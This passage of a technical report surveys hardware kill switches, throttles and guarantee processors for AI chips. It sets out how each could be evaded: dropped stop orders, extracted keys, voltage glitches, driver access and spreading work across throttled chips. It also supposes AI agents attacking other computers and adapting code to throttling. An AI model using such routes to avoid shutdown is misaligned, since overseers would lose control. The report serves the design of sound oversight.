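2. **Signature.** If the authoriser approves, it signs each number with a private key that never leaves its own premises. The signature is the licence.
3. **Check.** The block tests the licence with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. The licence has to fit the number that the block has just generated.
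4. **Allowance.** If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to a counter. It subtracts one for every operation it performs and stops at zero.

Petrie's main design uses a signature method called ECDSA, but an older one, RSA, is easier to show with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7, though real keys are far larger. The block's challenge is 5. The authoriser raises 5 to the power 7 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 14, and this is the licence. The block cubes 14, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches its challenge. If the owner submits 14 again when the challenge is 8, the calculation still gives 5, so the block rejects it.

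The random challenge prevents an owner from using one licence forever. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new challenge matches an old one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

A large allowance needs little hardware. A block that directs one piece of data per cycle at 1.41 billion cycles a second, the speed of NVIDIA's A100 GPU, performs about 122 trillion operations a day, and a 47-bit counter can hold that number. The counter resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so an operator who cuts the power can keep the chip from being useful by withholding its licence, even if someone else turns the power back on.

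Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, most of them for the signature check. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100.

A workload can't extend its own allowance by writing to memory, because the counter is inside the block. The block treats everything outside it as untrusted, including the microcontroller that carries the challenges and licences. An attacker who controlled that microcontroller could discard or corrupt a licence but could not forge one. An attack like GPUBreach should therefore be able to stop such a chip but not keep it running. This holds only if the chip's designers don't give the counters a memory address for another purpose, such as testing.

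The main weakness of licences as a kill switch is that they can take days to stop a chip. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop legitimate users. If a chip renews a three-day licence just before the authoriser decides to stop it, the chip can run at full speed for three more days. That delay may be acceptable for a stolen chip, but it is far too long for stopping an AI agent that is attacking other computers. A licence also doesn't specify what the chip may run, although Petrie suggests that later versions could approve only particular models.

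### A stop order on the memory path

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) takes the opposite approach, in which the chip runs normally until a trusted monitor outside it sends an order. The order travels along a path that the workload also uses.

When a GPU program writes data to memory, the data pass through the chip's caches and then along a set of wires called a bus. Forzani's Princeton thesis adds a circuit that monitors the bus for a particular kind of 64-byte message. The circuit is invisible to both the operating system and the model. When the circuit detects a valid message, it disables or slows the GPU's arithmetic.

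Any GPU program can write 64 bytes to memory, so the circuit has to distinguish real orders from fake ones. The monitor and the circuit share a secret key, which the monitor uses to encrypt each order and to calculate a 128-bit code from its contents. The circuit repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and accepts the order only if the codes match. A workload without the key would have to guess the code.

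A workload might also copy a real order and write it to memory again later. The replay counter keeps the copy from taking effect. It usually works like the sequence numbers in WADJET's gate. After order 41, a copy of order 41 has no effect, but order 42 still works.

The workload can write to the path that carries the order, but it can't produce a valid order, and no software interface gives access to the key or the counter. The remaining danger is that the real order never reaches the bus. If host software has to relay it, an attacker who controls the host can discard it, and the GPU will keep running. Petrie's design avoids this problem because the chip stops if a message is lost.

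Forzani also tried to hide the order by spreading it across ordinary-looking sentences, so that only a program that runs them through a language model can recover it. But the sentences were unusual enough for a statistical test to detect, and decoding them left a different pattern of activity on the GPU from normal inference. An attacker who knew about the scheme could probably find the order and block it.

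Each valid order toggles the chip between on and off, which could also cause problems. Suppose the monitor sends order 41 to stop the chip, receives no confirmation and sends order 42. If both arrive, the chip stops and then starts again. An order that specified "stop" or "run" would be safer.

The circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area, and it takes about 1,376 cycles to check an order, or roughly one microsecond at the A100's speed. Forzani wrote and verified the circuit code for two small GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. A data-centre GPU writes to memory through many channels at once, so it would need a circuit on each channel or a guaranteed route for the order.

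### Slowing a model instead of stopping it

An operator who only suspects a problem may hesitate to shut down a whole chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of throttles that an operator could tighten as suspicion grows.

A language model first reads the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates a reply one token at a time (decode). The researchers simulated an A100 and tested cuts to different parts of its memory system. They selected four throttles, three of them in the L2 cache, a fast store that all the GPU's cores share. The table shows the effect of reducing each resource to an eighth, or of making the cache take eight times as long to respond. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

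| Throttle | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode | Added flip-flops | Cycles to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less L2 cache for new data | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 |
| Longer delay for each L2 request | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | Not measurable in the same way |
| Fewer L2 replies per second | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000–7,000 |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to each core's shared memory | 63% | 17% | None | About 5,000 |

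Prefill and decode respond differently because they use memory differently. Prefill reuses the same data many times, so a smaller cache slows it. Longer memory delays affect it less because it has plenty of other work to do in the meantime. Decode spends much of its time waiting for memory, so longer delays slow it badly.

Each throttle changes level in a single cycle, but its full effect can take longer. The L2 cache has 16 sections, and the first throttle can close 14 of them to new data. Data already in those sections stay usable until the chip replaces them, so performance takes about 80,000 cycles to settle, or about 57 microseconds at 1.41 billion cycles a second. The paper's figure of 50 milliseconds is an error.

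An 80 per cent cut would slow a conversation from 57 tokens a second to about 11. An agent that needs 20 tokens to write a harmful command would take 1.8 seconds instead of 0.35. Throttling gives an operator more time to investigate a long task, but it won't prevent a short one. An attacker with access to five throttled chips could also recover much of the lost output by spreading work across them.

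The most effective throttle depends on the workload. When a system serves few users, it is the longer L2 delay. As more users share the chip, decode starts to behave like prefill, and the other throttles become more effective than the L2 delay between 512 and 1,024 tokens per batch. Most of the pairs of throttles that Ma and colleagues tested reduced performance less than they would have if their effects were independent. Two independent throttles that each halve performance would together leave a quarter of it. A few pairs reduced performance more than independent effects would, such as a smaller L2 cache combined with slower main memory during prefill.

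The L2 delay may be less effective in long conversations. It had much less effect on attention, the part of the model that draws information from earlier text, than on the rest of decode. Attention took only a small share of the time in the simulations, which covered up to 4,096 tokens of earlier text. Today's agents can work with far more text, and attention then takes a larger share of the time. Limiting the bandwidth of the GPU's main memory would probably work better in those cases.

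Throttling would disrupt the chip's other programs less than a shutdown would. Ma and colleagues ran six workloads from areas such as graphics and scientific computing, and the throttles slowed most of them far less than they slowed the language model. Turning off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything.

The setting that controls each throttle has no software interface, so a workload could not reach it through memory. A model might still rewrite its code to suit the throttled chip. Ma and colleagues argue that this would help little, because the software they tested already adapts to the memory available. That is plausible, but they did not test code written specifically for a throttled chip.

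They also leave open how the order to throttle would arrive, as long as it stays within trusted hardware. That condition is crucial because if a vendor let the driver control the throttle for convenience, an attacker with root access could restore full speed.

### A processor that checks the rules

Someone has to decide when to use an off-switch or throttle. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would automate some of those decisions with a secure processor beside the accelerator. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the memo that set out the plan, describes a processor that checks each job against rules agreed by several parties. The rules might limit the size of a training run, require a safety test during training or demand a current licence. The parties could change the rules later by jointly signing an update, without replacing the hardware.

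Petrie and Aarne developed the idea in a report for ARIA, a British research funding agency. They call the secure processor a guarantee processor and surround it with an enclosure that detects tampering. In their strongest design, which they call an interlock, the guarantee processor is on the only route by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. It can block a job that breaks the rules without relying on the accelerator's own reports.

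The network controller is a promising place for an interlock because another company could replace it without redesigning the GPU. The traffic there is also easier to handle, because an H100 reads its own memory at about 3 terabytes a second but exchanges only 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe. However, an interlock on the network can monitor only what enters and leaves the GPU, not what happens inside it.

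The guarantee processor could inspect the accelerator by reading its memory through DMA, which NVIDIA already lets other companies' devices do. But Petrie and Aarne warn that a skilled attacker might tamper with the data, since they pass through several components on the way. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode also blocked such reads when they wrote their report, so it would keep out an independent inspector as well as the cloud provider.

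The main problem with FlexHEG is that a processor that can read all of an accelerator's memory could copy the model's weights, and one that can also write to it could change them. Such a processor has the kind of wide access that made the accelerators in *Speed Kills* dangerous, and it could become a confused deputy in the same way. It also has to interpret data that the workload wrote, so a bug like the one GPUBreach exploited in NVIDIA's driver could give the workload the processor's access.

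Petrie and Aarne would reduce this risk by keeping the guarantee processor small and publishing its design. Inspectors could then compare the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to use three processors from different manufacturers and act on a majority vote, although they acknowledge that this may make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the chip. Giving the processor read-only access would also help, since many of the proposed checks don't require it to change anything.

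Whether a workload could alter the guarantee processor's state depends on where designers store that state. A separate processor can store its rules and records in memory that the accelerator cannot address. NVIDIA's GPUs already contain small processors that could do this job, and using one of them would be quicker. Petrie and Aarne quote a description of one, the GPU System Processor, as having "full access to everything in the GPU". But if it stored its rules in ordinary GPU memory, an attacker who corrupted the GPU's page tables might be able to change those rules.

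In September 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a safety platform with a similar structure for monitoring AI agents. It combines a software sandbox with Sentry, a monitor that runs on a separate BlueField-4 processor. NVIDIA (2026) later explained that BlueField-4 is on the agent's only path to the model. Sentry inspects the messages between the agent and the model, examines the memory of the environment in which the agent runs, and can contain the agent within milliseconds. Lacsina (2026) calls the system a hardware "kill switch", a term that NVIDIA's own descriptions avoid.

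Sentry cuts the agent off but does not disable the GPU. It has the same trade-off as Petrie and Aarne's processor would, because anyone who took over BlueField-4 could watch or block the agents on its server. The potential reach is large, since NVIDIA puts BlueField-4 in every computing and storage system of its Vera Rubin platform.

### What exists so far

The four research designs are at different stages, and none has been tested on a commercial AI accelerator:

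| Design | Where the chip keeps its stop state or limit | What a workload can do to it | If no message arrives | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded off-switches | A counter in each security block | Use up the allowance, but not add to it | The chip stops when the allowance runs out | Paper design |
| Forzani's kill switch | A circuit on the memory write path | Write to the path, but not forge an order | The chip keeps running | Circuit code verified on two small GPU designs |
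| Memory throttles | Settings in the memory system | Nothing, if the trigger also stays in hardware | The chip keeps its current speed | Simulation of an A100 |
| FlexHEG | The guarantee processor's own memory | Depends on where the processor is | Depends on the rules | Mostly proposals, with a prototype that measures power use |

The FlexHEG memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2025, the only prototype Petrie and Aarne described measured an accelerator's power use, which can help identify the kind of work it is doing. That evidence is useful, but the prototype falls far short of a processor that can inspect a job and refuse to run it.

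Even a finished design would take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add new hardware to all the leading accelerators. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become uncompetitive for frontier AI. Adding parts to existing machines would be faster but would give an attacker more chances to remove them.

### Physical tampering

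Someone who can open the machine may still be able to defeat a switch that memory requests can't reach. *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* (Amir, 2026) reports that in November 2026, physical fault injection undid factory restrictions on an NVIDIA card. Fault injection disturbs a chip so that a circuit briefly produces the wrong output, which can cause even a correctly designed check to approve something it should reject.

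Petrie's defence against this is to use many security blocks. If an attacker could fool any one block 90 per cent of the time, and the attempts were independent, the chance of fooling 1,000 blocks together would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵. But a disturbance to a shared power supply affects many blocks at once, so the attempts would not be fully independent. Petrie therefore suggests that blocks run their checks at random times and reset their allowances if they detect interference.

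An attacker could also try to rewire the chip with a beam of charged particles. The smallest features on modern AI chips are too fine for most tools of this kind to edit, and the attacker would have to alter thousands of places without breaking anything else. Petrie would make this harder by placing the security circuits right beside the ones that do essential work. The design is meant to withstand a secret $1 billion project to unlock at least 10,000 chips, which works out to at most $100,000 per chip. Nobody knows whether it could, because no chip with this design has been built.

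Forzani's circuit has a different weakness because it stores a secret key. Someone who extracted the key could send valid orders to slow the chip or restore its speed. Giving each chip its own key would limit the damage to that chip. Petrie's main design avoids the problem because the public key on the chip can check licences but not create them.

FlexHEG's enclosure would protect the whole assembly. A mesh of fine wires could run through its walls, and any cut would change the mesh's electrical properties. The system could respond by erasing its keys or permanently disabling the accelerator with a voltage surge. The system would need a battery to keep working while unplugged, and the enclosure would have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip without leaving gaps for an attacker's tools. Petrie and Aarne think governments could probably defeat the best enclosures available today,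 though they can't estimate the cost per device.

These attacks matter most for smuggled chips and international agreements, where the chip's owner may be the attacker. An AI workload can't take apart the machine it is running on without a person's help or control of equipment in the same building.

### NVIDIA's objection and the designers' replies

According to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, told an industry conference that most safety work is in software and assumes that the hardware is secure and that someone can switch it off. To make sure of both, Ho proposed measures including real-time kill switches in AI clusters and sensors that could detect unusual behaviour.

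NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects built-in kill switches. NVIDIA points out that its GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars, and argues that a built-in switch would be a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company compares the proposal with the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in means of government access. Researchers soon found flaws in the chip. NVIDIA accepts optional software controls that customers manage themselves, but calls a hardwired switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control".

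The objection about single points of failure is partly right. Having thousands of security blocks removes the single point of failure inside the chip, but all the blocks depend on the authoriser's private key. Someone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy of it could eventually disable every chip.

Petrie proposes dividing control of the key among several parties. If any three of five organisations could approve a licence together, a thief would have to compromise three of them, and the system would survive the loss of two. Secure hardware and backups in different places would give further protection. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. For a million chips, it would take more than 100 keys to keep the number exposed by one theft below 10,000. This could be expensive, because the public key is part of the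 chip's physical layout, so each new key would require a change to the manufacturing masks. It would also be impossible to replace a stolen key on chips already sold.

False triggers are harder to rule out. Cryptographic checks can reject a forged order but not a mistaken one from the real authority. Long licences protect users from short network failures, and Petrie suggests satellite links or even couriers as backups for longer ones. Throttles make a mistake less harmful because a slowed system can still do some work. Each of these measures also makes the switch slower or weaker in a real emergency.

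Using thousands of blocks makes the switch harder to bypass, but it also makes the chip more likely to fail, because every block must work. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that stopped it, about 1 per cent of chips with 10,000 blocks would fail. Petrie expects manufacturers to control this risk with the methods they already use for other circuits. They could include spare blocks, although a spare that took over too easily would help an attacker.

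NVIDIA's examples are a good argument against putting a remote switch in every GPU. A hospital scanner poses little risk of running a dangerous AI model, and stopping it could harm patients. The examples are less persuasive against a switch in accelerators sold for large AI clusters. The comparison with a secret backdoor is also weak, since Petrie and Aarne want outsiders to be able to inspect the design.

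Better engineering can't settle who should control the kill switch. Castro argues that foreign customers would distrust American chips that the US government could turn off, and notes that American officials have raised the same concern about Chinese cranes and connected cars. Requiring several countries to approve a shutdown might reassure some buyers, but governments would first have to agree on when to use the switch.

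NVIDIA has meanwhile accepted more outside control over how customers use its chips. In *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Udinmwen (December 2026) reported that the company requires cloud operators outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification tool, to keep advanced chips out of restricted countries. Verification doesn't turn a chip off, but requiring it is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's earlier argument that such controls should be optional and controlled by the customer.
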